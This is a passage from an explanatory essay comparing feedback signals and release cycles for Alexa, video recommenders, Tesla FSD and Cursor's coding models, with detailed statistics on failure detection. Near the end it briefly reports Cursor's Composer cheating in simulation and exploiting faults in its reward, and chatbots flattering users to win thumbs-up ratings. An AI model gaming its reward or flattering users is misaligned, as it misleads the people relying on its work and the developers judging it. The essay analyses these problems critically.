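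They took three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers and grouped requests into sessions, in which no two consecutive requests were more than 45 seconds apart. A session counted as a failure if the customer ended it by telling Alexa to stop, or gave up after Alexa couldn't handle the request. Every other session counted as a success. For a failing request *s*, the system then scored each possible replacement *t* as

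(chance of success straight after *t*) × (average number of times that customers who begin with *s* go on to say *t*).

The product is the share of customers who start with *s* and end satisfied with *t*. Suppose that out of 100 people who say "play maj and dragons", 60 then say "play imagine dragons" and 54 of those don't rephrase again, while 10 switch to "play pop music" and 9 of those don't rephrase again. The first replacement scores 0.54 and the second 0.09. From then on, Alexa silently replaces the failing request with the highest-scoring one, provided it does better than the original.

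In an A/B test, the replacements reduced failures by more than 30%. After three months in use, 11.8 replacements had made things significantly better for every one that had made things worse. Alexa mistakenly changed "play carter five by lil wayne" to "play carter four by lil wayne", a different album. Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that in such cases the original request had often failed for a while, so customers had asked for something similar instead. The system then treated the second request as what they had meant. Amazon added an automatic check that removed replacements with a higher failure rate than the original request.

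Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* that once Alexa replaces the wording of a request, the replacement affects the feedback the system later learns from. A customer who asks for one album and hears another will respond to the second, so the logs no longer show how Alexa would have done with the original words. Ponnusamy and colleagues designed a newer version of the system that tracks how well each replacement performs.

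### Spam reports, clicks and watch time

Someone who reports an email as spam also supplies the correct answer, because the filter only has to choose between spam and not spam. A brake press doesn't show what the car should have done, because it had many alternatives. But people may also report newsletters that they signed up for and no longer want. It is harder to detect when the filter hides a message that someone wanted, because she can only move it back to her inbox if she looks in the spam folder.

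Video services rely mostly on implicit feedback, meaning they infer users' judgements from behaviour such as watching a video to the end. This feedback is plentiful and requires no effort from users. However, people may keep watching a video because it irritates them, and skipping one doesn't reveal what they would have preferred.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) illustrates how far users' behaviour and opinions can diverge. Meta asked randomly chosen viewers of short videos to rate, on a scale of 1 to 5, how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. Its previous rules for inferring interests had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that slightly more than half of the videos they classed as matching a viewer's interests did not.

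Few people see the survey, so Meta trained a small model to predict the answers from its main system's existing predictions of each viewer's behaviour. Precision rose to 63.2%, and the share of truly interesting videos it identified rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. All of these figures come from Meta, which judged the model partly by the same survey used to train it. Still, using a few direct answers to correct much indirect evidence is a sound idea. A car company could similarly ask a random sample of drivers about a trip after they have parked.

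### The signals compared

The entries below describe typical cases, and each has exceptions.

| What the user does | Does it supply the right answer? | What a wrong signal costs the user | When harm shows | What it mostly measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over from a car | Often for the recovery, seldom for the original mistake | Little if the takeover is needless; a missed one can mean a crash | Usually within seconds | Failure, comfort and preference |
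| Accepts or rejects code | Only if the programmer then writes her own version | Time spent on repairs, or on writing code she could have accepted | At once, or months later | Immediate usefulness |
| Presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down | No | Almost nothing | Often late, or never | Satisfaction |
| Chooses between two answers | Only the better of the two | Almost nothing | Often late, or never | Relative satisfaction |
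| Interrupts a coding agent | Sometimes, in the next message | Lost progress, or unwanted changes to undo | Minutes to weeks | Failure, impatience and new information |
| Rephrases a request to Alexa | Usually | A few seconds | At once | Failure |
| Reports spam | Yes | Wanted mail may go missing later | At once for visible spam, late for hidden mail | Failure and annoyance |
| Clicks or keeps watching | No | Some wasted time | Slowly, if at all | Attention |

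### Whether a takeover is better evidence than a thumbs-up

There are three reasons to trust a driver's takeover more than a chatbot user's rating. The driver may be hurt if she ignores a real danger, whereas a chatbot user risks nothing by pressing either thumb. The driver also keeps driving after she takes over, so the car records an alternative to what it was doing. And she can see the road, where a mistake usually has visible consequences within seconds. A person who asks a chatbot about a medicine often doesn't know the answer, so she may thank it for a wrong one.

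The last point matters most, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose that 80% of a chatbot's answers are right, that users recognise a share *d* of the wrong ones, and that they never give a thumbs-up to an answer they know is wrong. Suppose also that they are equally likely to press thumbs-up on every other answer. A thumbs-up then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by

1 / (1 − *d*).

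If users recognise a quarter of the errors, a thumbs-up raises the odds that an answer is right from 4 to 5.3, and the probability from 80% to 84%. OpenAI would learn very little from it. In the earlier example of 10,000 stretches of driving, 2% contained a mistake, but 120 of the 218 takeovers, or 55%, came in a stretch with one. On these invented but plausible numbers, a takeover is far better evidence of a mistake than a thumbs-up is of a right answer.

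This advantage is much weaker when drivers also take over for comfort or preference. If drivers in the same example also took over in 10% of the stretches where the system made no mistake, because they wanted to take a curve faster or park in a different space, only 11% of takeovers would indicate a mistake. This is a realistic concern, since the Porsche drivers gave personal preference as the reason for more than half of their interventions. Drivers also have good reason to take over when they are merely unsure, because safety is at stake.

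Code is the main exception, because a programmer who runs the tests may find out within seconds that a suggestion doesn't work, even if it looked convincing. If 80% of answers are right and users recognise 90% of the errors this way, an answer that gets a thumbs-up has about a 98% chance of being right. The test result is better evidence than a thumbs-up, because it doesn't depend on anyone's mood and the developer can run the same test on the next version. GitHub uses build-and-test results to evaluate its models for this reason, although it notes that code that passes isn't always what programmers want. Tests also find only the faults they were written to detect.

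The comparison is also slightly unfair to chatbots because it sets takeovers, which are complaints, against thumbs-ups, which are praise. A takeover is more like a thumbs-down, which a user gives only after noticing something wrong, or at least something she dislikes. A thumbs-up is more like a trip without a takeover, which can be just as misleading. For example, a driver who doesn't mind speeding may not take over when the car speeds.

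## How many failures a fleet records

How much a developer can learn from takeovers, ratings and reports also depends on how many of them arrive. The basic relation is

expected events = exposure × rate,

where exposure is the amount of use, such as miles driven, and the rate is the number of events per mile. The actual count varies by chance. If events happen independently and the expected number is μ, the probability of exactly *k* events follows the Poisson distribution:

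e^(−μ) μ^*k* / *k*!

The number of events recorded typically differs from the expected number, μ, by about √μ. A developer who expects 100 events will usually see between 80 and 120, while one who expects 4 may easily see 1 or 7.

### Tesla's miles and collisions

Tesla's October 2026 safety report covers twelve months of driving with FSD in North America. According to the French site Tesla Mag, the report lists 9.48 billion miles and 1,579 major collisions, defined as those in which an airbag or another restraint deployed. That is about 26 million miles and 4.3 major collisions a day. At that average, chance alone would produce about five days a year with no major collisions and about twelve days with nine or more. The real variation is probably larger, because a snowstorm or a holiday weekend affects many cars at once.

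These are Tesla's own numbers, and nobody has audited them. Dividing total miles by total major collisions gives 6.0 million miles per collision, which matches the report's figure of 6,006,200. The mileage is also consistent with Tesla's public counter, which includes FSD driving outside North America as well. The counter showed 6.4 billion miles in Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) and 16.7 billion when Tesla Mag checked it just over eleven months later.

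Another Tesla document, *Article 39*, is less consistent with the safety report. It supports Tesla's application for approval in Europe and puts FSD's mileage in 2025 at nearly 2 billion. The safety report's February 2026 edition covered about 4.4 billion miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. The gap is too large to be due to rounding, but the two documents may cover different cars or periods.

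The collision count is harder to check. Carmakers must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, if driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) used these filings to count 950 Tesla crashes with airbag deployments between January and September 2026, or 3.5 a day. This is close enough to 4.3 to suggest Tesla's total has the right order of magnitude, although the filings include the older Autopilot and leave out Canada and Mexico. Tesla also submits the filings itself, so they aren't an independent check.

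The true number is probably higher. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, notes that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it. Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before impact. Senator Markey's office criticised this rule because dangerous driving by the software can make a driver take over shortly before a collision.

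A count can also rise simply because people drive more. The November 2025 edition of Tesla's report listed 715 major collisions in 3.6 billion miles. By October 2026, the number had more than doubled, while the rate per mile had fallen by about 16%. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, reports that Tesla's monthly crash filings to NHTSA rose from 135 in March 2026 to a record 236 in July. But Electrek reports that the fleet's daily mileage had already doubled between January and late April, from 14 million to about 29 million.

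The blog Motorhead argues that crashes have grown faster than mileage. By its own figures, airbag crashes rose about 2.7-fold in a year, while the mileage in Tesla's reports rose about 2.6-fold over a slightly different period. That difference is too small to be good evidence that the system got worse, but these totals are also not enough to show that FSD is safe.

### Detecting a bad release

If Tesla sent a new version to every car at once and it doubled the rate of major collisions, the fleet would have about 26 in three days instead of 13. The chance of 26 or more would be about one in 1,000 if the rate had not changed, so Tesla would have good reason to withdraw the version.

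In practice, Tesla would want a more sensitive alarm. If it investigated every three-day period with 21 or more major collisions, it would detect a doubling in the rate of major collisions within the first three days about 86% of the time, with about three false alarms a year. But by then the new version would have caused about 13 extra major collisions, which is why developers usually release a new version to a small group first.

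Testing a new version on a small group of cars limits the harm it can do, but also provides less evidence about whether it is safe. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) estimates that about 2.9 million Teslas have been equipped with FSD, so 1% would be about 29,000 cars. If they drive a typical amount with FSD on, they will average one major collision every 23 days at the normal rate. In a 30-day trial, Tesla should expect 1.3 major collisions if the new version is no worse and 2.6 if it is twice as bad. Three or more would occur in 14% of trials if the version is no worse and in 48% if it is twice as bad, so a month is too short to settle which is true.

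Smaller changes take much longer to detect. The table gives the approximate time needed for an 80% chance of detecting an increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

| Increase in major collisions per mile | Whole fleet | 1% of cars |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 days | 7 months |
| 50% | 7 days | Nearly 2 years |
| 20% | 38 days | 10 years |
| 10% | 5 months | 40 years |

A developer can get an answer sooner by counting something more frequent. Minor collisions help a little. The best-known public source for more frequent events is the FSD Community Tracker, where volunteers log their drives and disengagements. In a 2026 blog post, Roth used its data to estimate that version 14 had one critical disengagement (the tracker's term for a critical intervention) about every 1,950 miles. The volunteers aren't a random sample of drivers, so the last row below is only a rough guide:

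| Event | Miles per event | Whole fleet | 1% of cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major collision | 6.0 million | 4.3 a day | 1 in 23 days |
| Minor collision | 1.8 million | 15 a day | 1 a week |
| Critical disengagement | 1,950 | 13,000 a day | 130 a day |

With 130 critical disengagements a day in the small group, a doubling to 260 would be obvious within a day. This is a strong statistical reason to watch interventions during a rollout, but it depends on critical disengagements and crashes rising and falling together. They may not if, for example, a new version makes drivers pay less attention.

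### When there are no failures to count

A developer can still draw a conclusion from miles without a failure. If the failure rate is *r* per mile, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is

e^(−*rn*).

This falls to 5% when *rn* = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. So if a fleet drives *n* miles without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below

3/*n*.

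Statisticians call this the rule of three.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied an equivalent formula to deaths on US roads. The rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of fully autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. They calculated that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

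Tesla's fleet drives more in a day than those 100 imaginary cars would in a year, and it covers 275 million miles in about 11 days. With only 1% of the fleet, that distance would take nearly three years, so Tesla could not get this evidence about a new version from a small trial before releasing it widely.

Across the whole fleet, deaths do occur, so Tesla would have to count them and estimate a rate, which takes far more driving. Lambert reports that four of the crashes in Tesla's filings for July 2026 were fatal and happened with Autopilot or FSD engaged. With *x* events, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96/√*x* of the estimate. For a margin of 20%, the estimate must be based on (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that this would take 8.8 billion miles at the 2013 rate, which is eleven months of driving for Tesla's North American fleet.

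Showing that one rate is lower than another takes even longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with a true death rate 20% below the human rate would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that its rate was lower. Tesla's fleet would take 14 months to drive that far. For a 5% difference, it would need 215 billion miles, or about 23 years. Tesla will have replaced the software long before then, so the result would cover a mixture of versions. It would also measure the software together with the drivers who supervise it, whereas Kalra and Paddock were writing about cars that drive alone.

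### Fewer failures per mile

As a system improves, its users drive further between failures. A fleet needs about *k*/*r* miles to collect *k* examples of a failure that occurs *r* times per mile, so halving the rate doubles the mileage needed.

Tesla claims that its latest version has made critical interventions, its most valuable examples, much rarer. In the v15 release notes, which Teslarati reproduces, the company credits a new vision encoder, the part of the network that processes camera images, with "improving the critical intervention rate by 25x". The notes don't define a critical intervention or name the version that Tesla compared v15 with.

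If the claim is true, the fleet has to drive 25 times as many miles to collect the same number of examples. Based on Roth's estimate for v14, drivers using v15 would make a critical intervention about every 49,000 miles, and the fleet would record about 530 a day instead of 13,000. That is still plenty for measuring the overall rate, but not for collecting examples of a particular kind of failure. Suppose one critical intervention in 1,000 involves a car towing a boat. The fleet would record 500 of these in a little over five weeks under v14, but would need more than two and a half years under v15.

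Fleet growth can make up for only part of this. Even another doubling of daily mileage, like the one in early 2026, would offset only a factor of 2 out of 25. Clips recorded while people are driving can't make up the rest, because they don't show the new software's mistakes.

A 25-fold improvement would also be hard for anyone outside Tesla to confirm. By the rule of three, if drivers covered 5,850 miles on v15 without a critical intervention, they could say with 95% confidence that its rate was below one per 1,950 miles. They would need about 146,000 miles without one to show that the rate was below one per 48,750 miles, which would take 12 years for a person who drives 12,000 miles a year on FSD. Tesla's fleet covers that distance in about eight minutes, but only Tesla can see the result.

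There is some reason to doubt the claimed 25-fold improvement. Roth fitted a trend to six values from FSD versions since v10 and found that miles per critical disengagement doubled about once a year. At that pace, a 25-fold improvement would take about four and a half years. The trend is based on very few values and a sudden jump is possible, but a claim this far above the trend should come with a definition of the measure and a count of the events.

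### A tracker that is running out of events

The volunteer tracker already recorded too few critical disengagements for some purposes under v14. Its main measure, miles per critical disengagement, rose about 20-fold with v14.1, to 9,300 in city driving, then fell sharply when v14.2 reached many more cars. Some owners could easily have concluded that Tesla had made the software worse.

Roth checked whether inexperienced users had caused the drop, but excluding testers with less than 50 miles changed the share of drives without a critical disengagement by at most half a percentage point. A comparison of the same testers on v13 and v14 showed no decline. Roth concluded that the 9,300-mile figure had come from a handful of early drives that happened to go well.

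If the figure had rested on one critical disengagement in 9,300 miles, a second would have halved it, and the 95% confidence interval would have run from about 1,700 to 370,000 miles per event. The true value could therefore have been close to Roth's later estimate all along.

According to Roth, 76% of the tester records for v14 contain no critical disengagement. Roth infers this partly from blank entries, which may sometimes mean missing data, and a tester who has driven only a few hundred miles should not expect one anyway. Even so, most volunteers now add miles to the measure but no events, so a few testers determine whether it rises or falls.

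The shortage of recorded failures also limits which testers can be compared. Of 387 testers, only 17 had usable figures for both v13 and v14, because the tracker gave no usable figure for a tester without a critical disengagement. Among those 17, the share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points. This probably understates the improvement, because the comparison leaves out testers whose serious problems had disappeared.

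Disengagements of any kind were still common enough to show a change between versions. The share of drives without one fell noticeably in v14.3.2, including among experienced testers, and recovered in the next version. Roth treats the drop as a real regression, and owners had reported unnecessary braking and navigation errors in that version. The measure for critical disengagements hardly changed. A developer can therefore detect changes in comfort or navigation even when serious failures are too rare to compare, but those changes don't show whether serious failures have changed too.

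### Requests to Cursor and ratings of chatbots

Code assistants usually record plenty of events. At the 400 million requests a day that Jain reported for Cursor Tab, a fault that appeared once in a million requests would have occurred about 400 times a day. A trial on 1% of requests would have covered about 167,000 requests in an hour. If Tab showed a suggestion for a tenth of them and programmers accepted 30% of the suggestions, Cursor could have measured the acceptance rate to within 0.7 percentage points in that hour. Tesla would need years to measure the rate of major collisions that precisely in 1% of its cars.

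Chatbots have many users, but those users rate few of the answers. Google's Cider Chat, an assistant for the company's own programmers, has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that the programmers had rated only about 200 turns, or 0.6%, and that these ratings appeared in about 2% of conversations. The programmers also expressed opinions in their next messages, but only about 0.2% of turns were extremely negative and 0.03% extremely positive.

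People who tried Meta's research chatbot BlenderBot 3 rated replies more often. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that they rated about 4.5% of its replies and that 19% of conversations contained at least one rating. They may have been more willing to help because they knew the system was experimental. For an ordinary product, around 1% seems a better guess, although neither study covered ChatGPT.

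Even if users rated only 0.6% of answers, OpenAI would have more than enough ratings to compare two versions on average satisfaction. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users received ten answers a week, an assumption for illustration, they would rate 72 million of the 12 billion answers.

Even this many ratings may be too few to find a rare, serious error. Suppose one answer in 100,000, or 120,000 answers a week, gives a dangerous dose of a medicine. If users recognised a quarter of these and rated 0.6% of those, OpenAI would receive about 180 thumbs-downs for dangerous doses, among tens of millions of other ratings. Users may be more likely than average to report an answer they notice is dangerous, but OpenAI would still need a way to pick those reports out.

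### Repeated failures and new ones

Much of what a large fleet records is repetitive. If FSD misreads a faded lane marking at a busy junction, hundreds of drivers may take over there in a week. The hundredth clip confirms that the problem is common and may show it in different lighting, but the developer learns much less from it than from the first. Similarly, if a programmer rejects fifty of Cursor's suggestions in an afternoon because she is reading someone else's code, those rejections give Cursor only one piece of information.

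The Poisson formula gives an idea of how many different failures a fleet will find. A type of failure with rate *r* appears at least once in *n* miles with probability

1 − e^(−*rn*).

Suppose FSD had 1,000 types of failure that each happened once in 10 million miles, and another 1,000 that each happened once in 10 billion. On an average day, Tesla's North American fleet would encounter about 925 of the first group but only two or three of the second. After a year at the October report's mileage, it would have recorded about 949,000 failures:

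| | Common types | Rare types |
|---|---|---|
| Failures recorded in a year | 948,000 | 948 |
| Different types seen at least once | 1,000 | About 610 |
| Types never seen | 0 | About 390 |

Only about 1,600 of the 949,000 failures would be the first of their type. The fleet would miss about 390 types, and most of the rare types it found would appear only once or twice, too few examples to train on. A second year of driving would add another 949,000 failures but only about 240 new types.

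These numbers hold only if the car or the driver detects every failure, so the real yield would be lower. Collecting more examples from the fleet, as Tesla did with bicycles mounted on cars, helps only once somebody has found the first one. For types of failure that no car has encountered, a developer has to rely on simulation and on engineers who anticipate them.

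## How quickly a failure leads to a new release

A developer can lose time at eight stages between a failure and a working fix: noticing the failure, uploading a record of it, labelling, training, testing, getting approval where the law requires it, releasing the new version, and finding out whether the fix worked. Speeding up one stage helps little if another takes most of the time. If training and testing take three weeks and uploading takes a day, halving the upload time shortens the wait by about 2%.

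### Cursor's cycles

The first three stages take little time for Cursor Tab, because programmers accept or reject a suggestion within seconds and their choice serves as the label. Jain reported in September 2025 that rolling out a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. That allows 12 to 16 steps a day, each using data from 25 to 33 million requests. But each step changes the model only slightly, so fixing a fault may take many steps.

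Cursor now uses a similar method for Composer, the model behind its coding agent, which Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described in March 2026. The cycle goes as follows:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from their sessions.
2. Cursor's software converts the responses into rewards.
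3. The training program uses the rewards to adjust all of the model's internal settings.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint on its test tasks to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint.

The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release an improved Composer several times a day. Jackson and colleagues don't say how long each step takes. Users usually respond within an hour of an edit, so most of the five hours probably goes on gathering enough data, training the model and testing it.

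Most training for models like Composer happens in simulated coding environments, and Cursor could train Composer entirely in them. But developers can simulate a computer much more accurately than they can simulate the person using it, and training on real sessions removes the need to simulate that person.

### Why the data has to be fresh

Speed matters to Cursor partly because Composer's training, like Tab's, needs on-policy data. A developer can correct for older data by giving each record a weight of

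(new model's probability of the action) / (old model's probability of the action),

but the correction makes the result noisier. Suppose the old model made a certain kind of edit in 1% of cases and the new one would make it in 50%. Out of 10,000 old records, only 100 contain such an edit, and each has to count 50 times. With fresh data, the developer would have 5,000. The random error in the estimated acceptance rate is therefore about seven times larger with the old data (√50 ≈ 7).

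Jackson and colleagues add that old data makes training more likely to push a behaviour too far. For example, if users of the old model wanted shorter explanations, a developer who kept training on their responses would keep shortening the explanations even after users of the new model began to find them too short.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the method had these effects:

| Measure | Change |
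|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Delay before the response | −10.3% |

These improvements are modest. If the changes are relative and 10% of follow-up messages expressed dissatisfaction before, about 9.7% would now. Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates, sample size or margin of error, and the faster responses may explain some of the extra satisfaction. Still, small gains could add up if Cursor can repeat them many times, and it has at least measured whether edits remain in the code as well as whether users accept them.

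The cycle may slow as agents take on longer jobs. Jackson and colleagues expect users to leave an agent working in the background and return every few hours or less often. Cursor will then get fewer responses from users, but each will be a judgement on finished work, which should be more informative than a reaction to a single edit.

### Updates within minutes

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had a faster loop than Cursor's several years earlier. In a 2022 paper, its engineers described Monolith, a recommendation system that trains continuously on users' behaviour and updates the live model at intervals of minutes. These updates copy only the recently changed numbers that represent particular users and items. The rest of the network changes more slowly, so it is copied less often.

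Recommendations benefit from this speed because a person's interests can change in an evening and a new video has no viewing history. Some evidence still arrives late. A user may buy a product days after seeing it, so Monolith has to store the original record until it can match the record with the purchase.

### Tesla's menus and Tesla's driving

Tesla can change the touchscreen interface within days. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD v14.3.1 Rolls Out with Improved Parking UI and Highway Fixes* (2026) describes a release that came about a week after v14.3 and gave drivers a quicker way to open the parking options. When owners objected to the compulsory intervention menu later that month, Tesla revised it twice within days, according to WheelFront.

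Major changes to how the car drives take much longer. Tesla began releasing v13 in late 2024 and v14 in October 2025. Electrek's *Tesla releases FSD v14, first major update in a year* (2025) reports that Tesla attributed the gap to the team's work on the robotaxi service in Austin. Version 15 followed on 21 November 2026, more than 13 months after v14. That day, an owner complained to Musk that recent versions of v14 would not use the carpool lane and often changed lanes at the last second. According to Teslarati, Musk replied, "Should be fixed in V15". Most owners would still have to wait for the wide release in December.

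Tesla also makes smaller changes to the driving between major versions. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026) reports that Tesla began releasing v14.3 on 7 April 2026. By 24 October, it had reached v14.3.13. If every numbered version reached customers, Tesla released one about every 15 days. One of them, v14.3.9, introduced a feature that can switch FSD on to avoid a collision. Tesla announced it on 4 September, and Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion* (2026) reports that an improved version began going out on 19 September.

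Outsiders often cannot tell which failures a release fixes. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla FSD V14.3.13 rolls out with unchanged release notes* (2026) took the unchanged notes as a sign of bug fixes, but Tesla could also have retrained the driving network without mentioning it. According to ITHome's *特斯拉 FSD v15.0.2 开启推送，有望优化泊车功能*, v15.0.2 reached the first cars on 1 December with almost the same notes as v15.0.1. A Tesla engineer had promised parking improvements in the next version, but ITHome could not confirm that v15.0.2 contained them.

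Tesla hasn't published how long each stage takes. It can deliver a new menu within days, so when it fixes the driving, collecting examples, training and testing for regressions probably take longer than sending the software to the cars. In its notes for v14.3.3, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6* (2026), Tesla claims that it has improved its "model iteration speed" by rewriting the compiler, the program that prepares a trained network to run on the car's computer, but it gives no figure.

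### Reaching the cars and checking the fix

Most owners have to wait after a release begins. On 3 May 2026, nearly four weeks after v14.3 first went out, Teslascope's *Software Updates* listed five v14.3 builds that together ran on about 4.4% of the cars it tracked. Some of the other cars had older computers that could not run v14.3.

Tesla has to make a separate, smaller model for those computers. Teslarati's *Tesla's two defunct flagship models are getting a big upgrade* (2026) reports that Tesla trains it to copy the full model's behaviour, and that it is roughly 15% of the original size, according to early descriptions. Older Model 3 and Model Y cars began to receive this "v14 Lite" in late June 2026, almost nine months after v14 came out. Older Model S and Model X cars were still waiting in September. Some drivers with the Lite version reported big improvements, but others reported new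 hesitation and needless braking, so a fix that works in the full model may not work as well in the smaller one.

Finding out whether the driving has improved takes even longer. The reviewer in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) described the new display after 18 hours but wanted to drive a few hundred miles before judging the driving. That distance may be enough to judge lane changes or parking, but a driver would learn little about serious failures from it, since volunteers using v14 recorded a critical disengagement only about once every 1,950 miles.

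For crashes, this last stage is the longest. Detecting a 20% increase in major collisions would take about 38 days of data from Tesla's whole North American fleet, and by then the fleet would normally be running another release. About 65 major collisions would be expected in 15 days. That count typically varies by about eight by chance, so a 10% increase, which is six or seven extra collisions, would not stand out. Pooling several releases would give a clearer trend but wouldn't show which release had caused it.

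### What regulators add to the delay

In the United States, Tesla doesn't need a regulator's approval before it releases a new version of FSD. The regulator can act afterwards, and a recall may then reach owners as another software update. In 2023, Tesla recalled cars with FSD Beta and began sending the remedy over the air on 6 March, according to its *Update Vehicle Firmware to Improve Certain FSD Beta Driving Operations*. According to Tesla's *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10*, one change was that at yellow lights the software weighed how hard the car would have to brake against how long it would need to clear the intersection and how far across it would be when the light turned red.

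China requires more before the release. A notice that two Chinese authorities issued in February 2025 sorts updates into four groups, which the law firm CMS sets out in CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*:

| What the update does | What the carmaker must do |
|---|---|
| Leaves the car's main technical parameters unchanged | File the update with the authorities |
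| Changes those parameters | Get a permit for the change, then file |
| Concerns autonomous driving functions | Get a permit under the rules for admitting new vehicles |
| Removes a defect or carries out a recall | Follow the recall rules and stop making and selling the defective cars at once |

The carmaker must also explain each update to owners, get their consent before installing it, and tell them the result. It has 48 hours to report a crash that happens while driver assistance is in use, or 24 hours if somebody is hurt or killed. These reports could help failures get noticed sooner, even though the permits slow down the release.

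Chinese authorities tightened control of software updates at a meeting with carmakers on 16 April 2025, less than three weeks after three people died in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance shortly before it crashed. Reuters' *China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads* (2025) reports, from a transcript of the meeting, that carmakers could no longer use remote updates to test and improve driver assistance in customers' cars without approval. Xalq qəzeti's *China puts brakes on chaos in smart driving sector* adds, from leaked minutes, that the ministry wanted carmakers to issue fewer updates and to treat emergency updates as recalls or production halts. Energy Connects' *China Reining In Smart Driving Tech Weeks After Fatal Crash* reports that officials had come to see frequent updates as hasty fixes for defective products.

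It isn't entirely clear how much of this applies to a small retraining of the driving model. Under the February notice, a filing is enough if the main parameters stay the same, but those parameters now include details of the driver-assistance system, and the ministry's language in April was broader. Either way, a Chinese carmaker can't copy Cursor's five-hour cycle. It will tend to combine many fixes in one release, so more could go wrong with each release.

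European regulators also check the software before it reaches customers. The Netherlands approved FSD in April 2026, and by October eight EU countries had approved it, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD changed its mind mid-intersection* (2026). An EU-wide vote had slipped from 6 October to December at the earliest. Approval of the first version doesn't cover every later one. Under UN Regulation 156, which the EU applies to new cars, a carmaker has to assess whether an update affects anything the authorities approved and, if it does, get their agreement before releasing it. This assessment is easy for a new menu or an added function but harder for a retrained network, because the network may drive a little differently at every junction without gaining or losing any function.

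Waiting for approval can also lead to collisions. If a new version would prevent 10% of major collisions, delaying it by a month across a fleet like Tesla's in North America would lead to about 13 avoidable ones. A release that doubled the collision rate would cause about 13 extra in three days. Whether approval saves lives on balance therefore depends on how often it stops bad releases and how long it delays good ones.

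### Whether a fast loop corrects its own mistakes

Some developers would reply that frequent releases make a system safer because the company can repair its mistakes quickly. Jackson and colleagues make a version of this argument for Composer. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users who are trying to finish their work are less forgiving, so each attempt to cheat "essentially becomes a bug report".

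A new release can correct a harmful change only if users notice the harm, the evidence arrives before the next release builds on the mistake, and the developer can easily reverse the change. The reward also has to reflect what users want, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. When Composer exploited faults in its reward, training did not remove them, so engineers had to find the faults and change the reward.

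A rejected code edit meets all the conditions. The programmer sees that the edit is wrong and undoes it, and Cursor can use her response within hours. Because Composer runs on servers, Cursor can also go back to an earlier checkpoint without anyone installing anything.

Cursor's five-hour cycle is too short to catch some faults. An accepted edit with a hidden security hole, for example, may stay in the code for months. Cursor could wait longer to see whether edits survive, but the data would then reflect the current model less closely, and the method depends on fresh data.

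With a rare crash, people notice the harm, but the other two conditions aren't met. It may take weeks of driving across the fleet to show that a release has made crashes more common, and faster releases make this harder because the fleet drives fewer miles on each version before Tesla replaces it. Corrected software also can't undo an injury. Testing before release is therefore much more valuable for a car than for an editor, even if it delays some useful fixes. Tesla could get an earlier warning from takeovers if they rise when crashes do.

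A flattering answer does not meet the first condition. A user who is told that her business plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up and never connect the answer with the money she loses a year later. The developer receives her rating immediately and can easily replace the model, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update, but the ratings give it no reason to. Retraining on them every few hours instead of every few months would probably just make the chatbot flattering sooner.

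## When fewer interventions do not mean safer driving

Tesla offers a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions as evidence that FSD v15 drives better than its predecessor. It may well do so, but an intervention takes both a car and a person, and a change in either will change the count. The number of interventions per 1,000 miles is

*I* = *F* × *d* + *N*,

where *F* is the number of real failures per 1,000 miles, *d* is the chance that the driver notices a failure and acts on it, and *N* is the number of needless takeovers, those with no failure behind them. The failures that get past the driver number *F*(1 − *d*), and they are the ones most likely to end in a crash.

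Suppose the car fails twice per 1,000 miles, drivers catch 80% of the failures, and they also take over once for no good reason. The table shows three ways for the intervention rate to fall by the same amount:

| | *F* | *d* | *N* | Interventions | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2 | 80% | 1 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| The car fails half as often | 1 | 80% | 1 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Drivers catch half as many failures | 2 | 40% | 1 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
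| Drivers give up most needless takeovers | 2 | 80% | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

The number of missed failures halves in the first case, triples in the second and stays the same in the third, but anyone who sees only the interventions will report a 31% improvement in all three.

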